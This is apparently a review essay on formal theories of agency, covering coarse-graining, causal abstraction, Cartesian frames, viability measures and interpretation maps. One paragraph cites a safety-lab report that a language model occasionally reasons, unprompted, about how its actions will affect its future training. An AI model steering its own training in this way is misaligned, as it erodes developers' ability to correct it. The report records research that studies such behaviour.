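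The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the model an observer uses to describe them, including models that treat a system as if it reasoned. This gap is harder to identify. Horibe and Suzuki cite a finding that the signalling network behind *E. coli* chemotaxis is mathematically equivalent to an optimal strategy for climbing a gradient. The observer's model therefore matches the cell's dynamics, yet Horibe and Suzuki still count the bacterium as an agent. To resolve this, they propose changing the environment and seeing whether the system reorganises itself in a way that no fixed model would have predicted. One example is a line of fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations, whose visual system regressed and whose light-receptor genes acquired disabling mutations.

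Horibe and Suzuki accept that an observer could in theory build a model that included the process by which the system reorganises. The mismatch between the model's predictions and the organism's behaviour would then disappear, although the organism would not have changed. They therefore insist that the external gap is a difference in organisation and not just a failure of prediction. Their definition still holds when models improve, but one cannot measure the gap by comparing predictions with behaviour.

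### Seven systems

Under their definition, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. It must have the loop of internal coarse-graining and downward causation, and it must generate the constraints that govern it instead of receiving them from outside. They call the second condition teleological self-organisation and contrast it with structural self-organisation, in which patterns form under constraints from elsewhere. They apply the definition to seven systems:

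| System | Compresses its own detail | The result constrains the detail | Self-generated gap | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | No | Not applicable | No |
| Watt governor | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Braitenberg vehicle | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Deep learning systems | Yes | Yes | No | No |
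| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data, such as images, into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct them. It fails because those numbers do not regulate the network. The Braitenberg vehicle fails both structural conditions because it contains no macroscopic variable.

The Watt governor is a less clear case. Many combinations of steam pressure and load give the same speed and so the same arm angle, and the arms' inertia smooths out rapid fluctuations, yet Horibe and Suzuki deny that its mechanical coupling compresses information. A bacterium also compresses information about its surroundings through physical coupling, when molecules bind to its receptors. The table therefore needs a further criterion for when physical coupling counts as compression, which the paper does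 not supply.

Horibe and Suzuki's category of "deep learning systems" includes large language models and world models, which are networks that simulate an environment to help choose actions. Their layers compress the input, and the compressed states affect later predictions and actions, so these systems meet both structural conditions. They fail only because designers chose the objective and training adjusts the systems to fit it. Humans get the highest rating because they also form long-term commitments and accounts of themselves that change how they behave.

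### Where the objective comes from

The classification in the most contested row of the table therefore depends on the origin of the objective, not on coarse-graining. Flack does not require a self-generated goal, and discusses both deep neural networks and macaques as systems that may coarse-grain and use the result.

Other authors agree with Horibe and Suzuki that the origin matters. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people set the criteria of success for current AI systems from outside, through labels, target states or reward functions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls the norms of a program that learns from an engineer's rewards "borrowed, not generated". It argues that adding a reward for curiosity only replaces one human-designed objective with another.

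But natural selection is also outside the organism it shapes. The bacterium came to associate warmth with a loss of oxygen because its ancestors' environment favoured cells that did so. The experimenters later selected against this association by using a reversed environment, which they chose as deliberately as an engineer chooses a training task. If an outside source disqualifies a trained network, it seems it should also disqualify the evolved strain.

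One reply is that an outside pressure can become a system's own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes natural selection as an external force that evolution turned into an internal drive. An animal that spits out a poisonous berry rejects a bad action before the poison can kill it. On this account, the bacterium's goals are its own despite their origin, but this leaves open whether training could do the same for an artificial system.

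Another reply is that selection does not set a goal. According to *A Matter of Time*, an outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, whereas an autonomous organisation generates its own most basic goal, to remain viable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* adds that evolution cannot be the original source of agency, because evolution requires units that already survive and replicate.

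This second reply is stronger, but it changes the criterion to whether the system's continued existence depends on the variables it computes, whatever process produced them. Suppose someone assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, which went on to feed and divide like the original. A test of origin would classify the two differently despite their identical organisation and behaviour, whereas a test of dependence would classify them alike. The dependence test would also explain why a bacterium differs from a typical language model, since people keep powering and repairing the computers the model runs on even when its answers are wrong.

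Potter and Mitchell would resist removing history completely, since it is one of their eight criteria for an agent to be a cause in its own right. Horibe and Suzuki themselves suggest that artificial agents may need to meet internally generated conditions of viability, and to run on computing systems that persist only if they maintain their own organisation. If this requirement is decisive, self-maintenance is the main test of agency, and internal coarse-graining explains how an agent steers itself.

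The claim that training closes the external gap is also too strong. Training adjusts a system to fit an objective on the cases it meets, and several internal processes can fit those cases equally well but behave differently on others. In Horibe and Suzuki's own example, artificial agents that had evolved to forage in competition kept the same pattern of choices when researchers tested them without competitors. A trained system can also take account of its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will affect later training, though it appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

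Horibe and Suzuki could answer that a mismatch with the designers' objective is not enough, because the system must also have generated the constraints that cause the mismatch. That answer again relies on where the constraints came from, not on how large the mismatch is.

They acknowledge as a further limitation that the measures they recommend are themselves external evaluations. These measures include effective information and the closure measures, which they use as checks, and an index of downward causation from *Reconciling emergences*. In that paper's definition, a macroscopic feature exerts downward causation if it predicts something about a part's future that no single part's present state predicts.

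The two-bit system with a' = a XOR b and b' = b shows how this can mislead. If a and b are independent fair coin flips, neither alone predicts the next value of a, but the feature "a and b differ" predicts it perfectly. The feature therefore exerts downward causation by this definition, although the system has no separate mechanism that computes the feature and then acts on a. Horibe and Suzuki accept that such statistics are not the system's own variables, which researchers have to find in its biochemical or computational mechanisms.

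## Agents that appear or disappear when a model is made coarser

One can also look for agents in a model of a whole situation by checking which of its variables behave like an agent's choices. Merging or dropping variables can change which agents one finds, even though the situation stays the same.

### Behaviour that adapts to its consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

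Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse goes left or right, but on the ice it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, or if the mouse usually slips, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that learns of the change will switch.

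The model has two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens in one trial, such as the mouse's decision, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a mechanism variable that specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanisms here are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese. When an experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, over enough trials for the mouse to learn, only the decision rule responds to changes in the others.

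A further test separates goals from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the chance of slipping, which shows that its position was only a means to getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure identifies the agents, decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available response.

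What the procedure identifies as an agent, a decision or a goal depends on what the model includes. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal, and if the model leaves out the decision, the procedure can label the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues add that coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure finds any agents, but they do not work out when.

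### When a coarse causal model is faithful

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, take up this question for groups. They also use models with mechanism variables, and they compare a fine model, in which each member of a group has its own decision, with a coarse model, in which the group makes one decision. Someone has to supply three things to connect the models:

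- an alignment, which states which fine variables correspond to each coarse variable;
- a map τ, which translates the values of the fine variables V into values of the coarse variables V\*;
- a map ω, which translates interventions on the fine mechanisms into interventions on the coarse ones.

The coarse model is a faithful abstraction if, for every fine intervention y that ω can translate,

P(τ(V) | set y) = P(V\* | set ω(y))

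In other words, intervening on the fine model and then coarsening the result gives the same probabilities as coarsening the intervention and then running the coarse model. If a model has several solutions, the two sets of results must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on a coarse mechanism has a counterpart in the fine model.

A group then counts as a collective agent if a faithful coarse model represents the group with a single decision rule that is rational given some goal. The usual standard of rationality is best response, which means choosing whatever gives the highest expected payoff when everything else is held fixed.

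The simplest example has two agents, here called Ann and Bob, who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff.

| | Bob chooses 0 | Bob chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent that made both choices would choose 1 and 1, for a payoff of 2. But if Ann and Bob each make a best response, they can also settle on 0 and 0, because either of them would lose by switching alone. The fine model has two solutions and the coarse model has one, so the coarse model is not faithful, and by this standard Ann and Bob are not a collective agent even though they share a goal.

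Ann and Bob can become a single agent if they reason differently. Under first-mover rationality, each assumes the other will adapt to their choice. Both then choose 1, and the single-agent model is faithful. They must also settle ties the same way. If every matching pair had a payoff of 1 and every other pair had a payoff of 0, Ann could reasonably choose 0 while Bob chose 1.

Whether Ann and Bob count as one agent also depends on the range of possible environments. Suppose that each person's choice adds a fixed amount to the payoff, whatever the other does, and that no two choices are equally good. Each person's best response is then part of the best pair, so the fine model always has the same single solution as the coarse one. Ann and Bob therefore count as one agent even under ordinary best response if ω covers only payoffs of this kind, but not if it also covers payoffs that require coordination.

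This improves on the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, which assigns decisions with the same goal to the same agent. They report that their procedure wrongly treats a robot and the human it assists as one agent.

### A learning program with two parts

Coarsening can also reveal a goal that none of the parts has. In an actor-critic system, a type of learning program, the critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The critic's goal is an accurate estimate and the actor's is a high one, so neither part's goal is the reward itself. Yet the system as a whole appears to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested a coarser model with a single agent that pursues reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this model is a strong abstraction of the finer one.

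For example, suppose one action leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each leads to state 0.

| Which state gives the reward | Critic's estimates | Actor's choice | Choice of one agent that maximises reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | Second action | Second action |
| State 0 | 0.8 and 0.1 | First action | First action |

The two descriptions always agree because this critic calculates the expected reward exactly. If the critic were still learning, the coarse model would be only approximately right. If someone froze the critic's estimates before moving the reward from state 1 to state 0, the actor would keep choosing the second action. The coarse model cannot represent this intervention because it has no variable for the critic. The single agent therefore exists in the coarse description only while the critic can adapt.

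### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a property of the fine model can rule out agency in the coarse one. They define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of responding to its inputs changes in at least some circumstances. Without this condition, anything would count as an agent, because every choice is a best response if the payoff is constant.

Their proposition concerns a strong abstraction and one of its coarse decision variables. The variable cannot be a non-trivial agent if:

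1. the fine mechanisms that correspond to it never respond to changes in other mechanisms;
2. the translation of its inputs into coarse values never merges two different inputs.

The first condition means that the parts always respond to the same inputs in the same way. The second means that the coarse inputs keep every difference the parts might respond to. The group's response to its coarse inputs therefore cannot change either. For example, a committee whose members follow fixed voting rules cannot become an adaptive agent when someone describes it as a single voter, as long as the description keeps all the information the members vote on.

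The second condition is necessary. Suppose an animal has a fixed reflex to turn left in red light and right in blue light, and a coarse model records only whether a light is on. If someone replaces red lamps with blue ones, the animal's response to "light on" changes from left to right, although its reflex is the same. In the coarse model, the animal's decision rule changes with the environment, so coarsening has turned a fixed reflex into a non-trivial agent.

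The reflex also shows that the definition of a non-trivial agent is easy to satisfy. If the payoff is constant, every response is rational, so any mechanism that changes with its surroundings qualifies, even a wooden door that sticks more in a damp climate. The proposition still holds because it rules out such changes altogether, but showing that a system is an agent requires a goal that helps predict its behavior.

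Jørgensen and colleagues tested this last requirement in a simulation where five countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much to pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the country's goal. They then predicted pollution by treating each country as one agent, and compared the average error with that of a baseline that ignored the interventions.

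| How each country decides | Error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises the citizens' total benefit, with payments that reward honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| It takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result was nearly guaranteed, because the sum of the citizens' goals has the same mathematical form as the goal the model assigns to a country. The median vote is a better test, because a country using it might not have behaved as if it had such a goal. In the last case, the outcome depends on who is drawn, so a model that predicts one level of pollution for each intervention was bound to have large errors.

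### Cartesian frames

The causal models describe what a system would do. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant developed, describe only what it could do. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each combination. One can write a small frame as a table, as in this example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*:

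| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a property of the world if some row has that property in every column, and can prevent it if some row lacks it in every column. The agent controls a property if it can do both. In this example, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

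Observation is also defined in terms of an agent's options. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it has an option that gives the same result as the first when the property holds and the same result as the second when it doesn't. The agent in the table does not observe rain, because it has no option of taking an umbrella only if it rains.

To coarsen the worlds, one applies a function that sends each detailed world to a less detailed one, and replaces every entry in the table accordingly. The same four worlds can be coarsened in several ways:

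| What the coarse worlds record | Results of taking the umbrella | Results of leaving it | What the agent controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it has an umbrella | yes, yes | no, no | the umbrella | nothing |
| The weather | rain, sun | rain, sun | nothing | the weather |
| Whether it gets wet | dry, dry | wet, dry | nothing | nothing |

If the coarse worlds record only the weather, the agent's two options have identical results. Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one option, so the agent no longer has a choice. It still counts as observing the weather, because an agent with only one option trivially has every conditional policy. In the last row, the agent can ensure that it stays dry but not that it gets wet, so it does not control whether it gets wet.

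Coarsening can also simplify the environment. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent either asks for chocolate or doesn't. There are four possible environments, since the available fruit may be apples or oranges and there may or may not be chocolate. The agent likes both fruits equally. If the coarse worlds record only how much it enjoys its snack, the kind of fruit makes no difference to any result, and the four columns become two:

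| | Fruit only | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

This resembles Ay and Löhr's Umwelt construction, which groups world states that the agent cannot tell apart. But here the grouping depends on which results someone chose to record, not on the agent's sensors.

*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, gives the general results. If the fine and coarse descriptions can both express a property, the agent controls it in one exactly when it controls it in the other. Coarsening can therefore remove control of a property only if the coarse description cannot express that property. But an agent can observe a property in the coarse description without observing it in the fine one.

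*Functors and Coarse Worlds* illustrates this with a computer program that must say whether a given number is prime. The program can work out the answer, which heats the machine, or answer without thinking, which keeps it cool. It can also heat the machine without working out the answer, and then give either answer. To observe whether the number is prime, the program would need an option that matches "say prime without thinking" when the number is prime and "say not prime without thinking" when it isn't. It has no such option, because it can't always give the right answer and keep the machine cool. If the worlds leave out the heat, working out the answer matches the right unthinking answer in each case, so the program can observe whether the number is prime.

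### A frame for Ann and Bob

A Cartesian frame describes Ann and Bob differently from a causal model. If we take Ann as the agent, Bob's choice is her environment, and their payoff table is already a frame. Ann can prevent a payoff of 2 by choosing 0, but she cannot ensure one, because Bob might choose 0. If we take the pair as the agent, it has four options and an environment with only one state. The pair can both ensure and prevent a payoff of 2, so it controls whether the payoff is 2.

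Ann is what Garrabrant and colleagues call a multiplicative subagent of the pair, which means her choice and Bob's together make up the pair's choice. They use the same idea to describe a corporation as one agent, as several departments or as many employees.

In a Cartesian frame, Ann and Bob together are an agent regardless of how they behave. The frame includes the option "both choose 1" whether or not they could coordinate on it. In the causal model, they fail to form a collective agent because they might get stuck both choosing 0. So a frame shows what the pair could achieve if it were a single agent, but not whether it acts like one.

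The modeller also chooses how to divide the system into agent and environment. Swapping the rows and columns of the umbrella table makes the weather the agent, with control over whether it rains. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this symmetry as a key feature of the theory. The symmetry makes frames useful for comparing boundaries, but deciding which boundaries enclose agents requires some other test.

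### A package that lasts and makes a difference

In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) requires an agent to persist as well as to have options. The six "birds" are processes, such as feasibility constraints and the spending of resources, from which Tsiokos derives large-scale objects in a wider theory. An agent is a "package" that meets three conditions. A package is a coarse-grained thing that remains in place while its hidden details change.

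First, it must be viable. Viability was a number for semantic information, but here each state is either viable or not. One starts with all the states that count as safe, removes any state from which no available action is certain to lead to a state in the set, and repeats this until no more states need removing. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

Suppose a robot is safe while it has 1, 2 or 3 units of charge, and uses one unit per step. If it cannot recharge, the procedure removes state 1, then 2, then 3, and the kernel is empty. If the robot can recharge to 3 units, but only when it is down to 1, all three states stay. If that recharge has even a 1% chance of draining the battery completely, the kernel is empty again.

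Second, the coarse-graining must be stable. For each macrostate x, one randomises the hidden details, runs the system for a fixed number of steps under a chosen policy, and records the most common macrostate, E(x). The macrostate passes if

E(E(x)) = E(x)

The packaging defect is the share of macrostates that fail. If A usually becomes B, and both B and C usually become C, then only A fails, so the defect is 1/3.

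Third, the agent's actions must affect something outside it. Tsiokos measures this by empowerment, the most information, in bits, that the agent can transmit to a chosen outside variable by choosing among the action sequences it has the resources to carry out. Four sequences that reliably lead to four different outcomes give 2 bits. If every sequence leads to the same outcome, empowerment is zero.

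### The ring world

Tsiokos calculated all three measures for a simulated agent that moves left or right around a ring. The agent has a limited budget, a two-phase clock and a hidden bit that records whether it is damaged. It can use part of its budget to repair the damage. The coarse description keeps the agent's position, budget and phase but leaves out the damage. The outside variable for empowerment is the agent's position.

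Over two steps, the packaging defect was 1 without repair and 0 with repair, which Tsiokos interprets as evidence that maintenance turns the package into a stable object. However, the comparison does not isolate repair, because the agent without repair always moves right, while the other spends some steps repairing itself instead. Movement can also raise the defect, because the macrostate includes position. Even an undamaged object would have a defect of 1 if it kept moving the same distance around the ring, unless each run brought it back to where it started.

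A second set of results compares versions of the ring world with different features removed:

| Version | States in the viability kernel | Median empowerment over two steps | Packaging defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64 | 1.661 bits | 0.333 |
| Order of moves has no special effect | 64 | 1.122 bits | 0.333 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Imperfect repair | 64 | 1.557 bits | 0 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 0.794 bits | 1 |

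Removing repair empties the kernel, so there is no agent, yet the packaging defect is zero. The defect can be zero because all of a system's macrostates lead to the same dead end. The version with imperfect repair also has a lower defect than the standard version. These results support viability as a condition for agency better than they support the packaging defect, for which Tsiokos sets no threshold.

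The first two rows show the effect of the timescale. In the standard version, the distance the agent moves depends on the phase of the clock, so going right and then left can have a different result from going left and then right. Both versions have an empowerment of 1.049 bits over a single step, and their empowerment differs only when the agent can make two or more moves.

Tsiokos also varied the probability of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the cost of repair from 0 to 7, counting damaged states as unsafe. The kernel ranged from 56 states to none, and empowerment from 2.32 bits to zero. Tsiokos describes the kernel as collapsing when noise rises and the repair cost becomes too high. But only the repair cost can affect the kernel gradually, because a state is excluded if any possible outcome is unsafe, however unlikely. A 10% chance of damage therefore gives the same kernel as a 70% chance.

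Misplacing the boundary between agent and environment can make an agent appear where there is none. In one test, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. Mistaking the schedule for the agent's own action gives an empowerment of 1 bit, while correctly placing it in the environment gives zero.

### What the environment contributes and what someone must supply

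| Formalism | What it takes from the environment | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Possible changes in how actions affect outcomes | Variables at both levels and the translation between them |
| Cartesian frames | The states the environment might be in | The agent's options, the environment's states and the worlds to distinguish |
| Six Birds | The futures that affordable actions can lead to | The boundary, the actions, the coarse description, the outside variable, the time horizons and a policy |

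Whether a thermostat controls its heater, for example, depends on which options we attribute to it. Suppose its only rule is to turn the heater on below 20 degrees. If we say it can choose between "on" and "off", it controls the heater in a Cartesian frame and can have up to 1 bit of empowerment over it at each step. If we count its fixed rule as its only option, it controls nothing and has no empowerment. The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues doesn't depend on this choice, because the thermostat would follow the same rule even if the heater started to cool the room.

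The adaptation test is therefore the best of these at excluding systems that only seem to choose. But it requires experiments that change how a system's actions affect the world, and its result still changes if we include the thermostat's designers. Applying it to a coarse model also requires choosing how to translate interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues place few general restrictions on this translation and expect further ones to depend on the context. Such restrictions matter because a convenient choice of inputs and interventions was enough to make the animal with the fixed reflex an agent.

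## Arguments for and against treating agency as relative

Every formalism so far has needed someone to supply something, such as a boundary, a set of variables or a viability function. Some authors conclude that agency itself is relative to such choices. Their argument has four steps:

1. A test for agency gives an answer only after someone has fixed a boundary, a grain and a standard for what counts as a goal.
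2. There is more than one defensible way to fix each of these.
3. For some systems, different choices give different answers.
4. Those systems are therefore agents only relative to a choice.

Abel and colleagues give the fullest defense of the view that agency is relative. They start from the three conditions of 2009 and add adaptation to a goal as a fourth. To argue that the boundary is relative, they use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. To argue the same about the source of action, they compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. The bird seems to be the source of its movement and the wall does not, but a causal model supports this distinction only for a particular choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

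Goals are harder to identify. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a goal from behaviour, but a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour. Adaptation is similarly ambiguous. The animal's fixed reflex to red and blue light is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule that produces the output has to change.

These examples support the second step well, but they don't justify Abel and colleagues' further claim that the choices are arbitrary. In Bohr's example, the person's activity is a reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than the other. The examples also don't show that the answer always varies. If a rock has a goal by some standards but doesn't adapt by any defensible one, it isn't an agent whatever else one chooses. Abel and colleagues allow for such cases by claiming only that the conditions vary for "nearly all", "many" or some systems.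 They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave to later work a formal definition of a frame, a proof and a principle for choosing between frames.

### Agents and devices

An earlier proposal, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), makes the relativity explicit and uses it in calculations. It starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either by its physical workings or by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. A system is called a device when it is described by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent when it is described by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing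 its weights.

To turn this into a number, an observer lists possible devices and possible agents and gives the two groups equal prior probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They modelled a device as choosing its next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, and an agent as heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better fit.

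| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

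For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are about 940 to 1.

On a sixth path, whether the triangle counts as an agent depends on which goals the observer considers. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. The device description scored 64.5, better than the 92.1 for an agent with a fixed goal, so an observer who considered only fixed goals would conclude that the triangle was a device. An observer who allowed for switching goals would conclude that it was an agent, because that description scored better still, at 30.3.

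The two observers are not equally right, because the switching agent fits much better than either alternative. Their disagreement looks more like one observer's oversight than like relativity. However, even considering every possible description may not give an answer that is independent of the observer. If the list of devices includes every computer program, some of those programs work out the best way to reach a goal. Any agent can then also be described as a device running such a program, which adds at most the program's length to the description. The evidence for an agent therefore has a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

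Penalising slow programs causes the opposite problem. The penalty doesn't count the time agent descriptions spend on planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. Whether an ideal observer classifies a system as an agent can therefore depend on a choice of penalties that the system's behaviour does not justify.

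### Interpretation maps

Another approach looks inside the system and asks whether its states could stand for beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define an interpretation map, ψ, which assigns each internal state y a set of probabilities ψ(h|y) for some hidden variable h. The observer also supplies a model, φ(s|h), which gives the probability of each input s for each value of h. In the simplest case, where h never changes, the interpretation is consistent if

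ψ(h|y) φ(s|h) = ψ(s|y) ψ(h|y')

whenever input s can take the system from state y to state y'. Here ψ(s|y) is the probability of the input according to the beliefs assigned to y. The equation is Bayes' rule, and it requires the beliefs assigned to the new state to be the ones that a perfect reasoner would reach after seeing the input.

One example is a counter with two possible inputs, labelled heads and tails. It goes up by 1 on heads and down by 1 on tails. An observer can interpret the counter as working out which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four. If both coins are equally likely when the count is 0, the probability of the first coin at count k is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ). The observer can also interpret the same counter as distinguishing between a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and one that does so one time in ten.

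| Count | Probability of the heads-biased coin, if the biases are 3/4 and 1/4 | The same, if the biases are 9/10 and 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing about the counter makes one more correct than the other. But some interpretations fail. Suppose the coins land heads 80% and 30% of the time. After one head and one tail, the counter returns to 0, so the assigned probability is again 0.5, but Bayes' rule gives 0.43.

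Interpretations can also differ in how much detail they keep. Consider a machine that counts heads and tails separately. One can interpret it as deciding whether a coin's bias is 3/4 or 1/4, in which case only the difference between the counts matters, or as estimating a completely unknown bias, in which case both counts matter.

| Tosses so far | Probability of heads next, if there are two possible coins | The same, if any bias is possible |
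|---|---|---|
| 5 heads, 3 tails | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 heads, no tails | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The first interpretation coarse-grains the machine's states and the second keeps them apart, but both satisfy the consistency equation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states. This machine and the simpler counter could be indistinguishable from outside, for example if each only signalled whether heads was ahead.

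The consistency equation has no term for the environment. If someone connected the counter to a turnstile, so that it went up when a person entered and down when a person left, the interpretation in terms of coins would be just as consistent, although there would be no coin. Virgo and colleagues intend this, because a reasoner can be consistent and wrong. They allow that a designer's intentions or natural selection might favour one interpretation, but the system's own dynamics can't. Interpretation maps are therefore relative to an observer in a way that the measures of autonomy and viability are not, because the environment does not narrow the choice of map.

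### Interpreting a system as pursuing a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which actions earn rewards that depend on a hidden state, which can only be inferred from observations. A system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if the beliefs assigned to its states update consistently and its action in each state is the best one given those beliefs. They propose defining an agent as the system together with the problem, which makes the interpretation part of the agent.

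Suppose the counter now signals "heads" when the count is 0 or more and "tails" otherwise. An observer can say that its goal is to guess the next toss or to name the coin's bias. The signal is optimal for both goals. No experiment on the counter would reveal a reward, because the counter never has to receive one.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reintroduce the environment in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of system and environment. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of joint states that the system and environment never leave once they enter it. Each internal state then corresponds to a belief, the set of environmental states that can accompany it within that collection. They proved that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs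 about its environment and as always believing that its goal is satisfied.

In one example, a thermostat raises the room's temperature by one degree per step while heating and lets it fall by one degree per step while resting. After each change, it heats if the room is below 20 degrees and rests otherwise. The good set is all temperatures from 18 to 21 degrees.

| Collection of joint states | Belief assigned to "heating" | Belief assigned to "resting" |
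|---|---|---|
| Smallest | The room is at 19 | The room is at 20 |
| Largest | The room is at 18, 19 or 20 | The room is at 19, 20 or 21 |

Both rows satisfy the theorem. But no observer can interpret this thermostat as keeping the room above 25 degrees, because it lets the room cool from any higher temperature. The dynamics thus rule out many goals but still allow more than one. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the observer has to choose the boundary, the goal and how the system achieves it.

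### If anything can be an agent

If an agent is whatever someone can describe as one, the definition excludes nothing. Abel and colleagues themselves point out that one could say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. The good regulator theorem applies even to a doorstop, which keeps a door open just by being there.

Virgo and colleagues reply that the doorstop's model is trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief assigned to it never changes, however complicated the environment is. They contrast it with a detective, who finds the culprit by eliminating suspects and whose beliefs change with each clue. On this view, the important question is how much the assigned beliefs depend on what happens to the system. Comparing agents with devices also excludes some cases, including the triangle that ran in circles.

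A stricter way to exclude trivial cases is to require that a system have a non-trivial interpretation. In the 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues found that a system with finitely many states has one only if some of its transitions are impossible. This requirement excludes too much, because giving a finite system even a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other, whatever the input, would remove all its non-trivial interpretations, although it might behave almost exactly as before. Cells are noisy, so interpreting them would probably require approximate consistency, which neither this paper nor the one on POMDPs defines.

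The objection therefore applies to the view that one suitable description is enough to make something an agent, but not to views that compare or grade descriptions. Those views still need a threshold, and nobody has said how non-trivial a model must be.

### Agents that set their own boundary

*A Matter of Time* objects that if agency only requires an observer to identify a preferred state, the concept cannot distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user or theorist assigns to it. On this view, a real agent produces its own boundary and norms, so an observer has nothing left to choose.

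On this view, the stick in Bohr's example is outside the organism, because a body repairs its skin but not a stick. The answer does not depend on what the person is doing. This helps if we want to know what the organism is, but it is a disadvantage if we want to explain how a blind person finds the kerb, because it is the tip of the stick that touches the pavement. Which boundary is useful can therefore still depend on the observer's question, even if the organism maintains only one of them.

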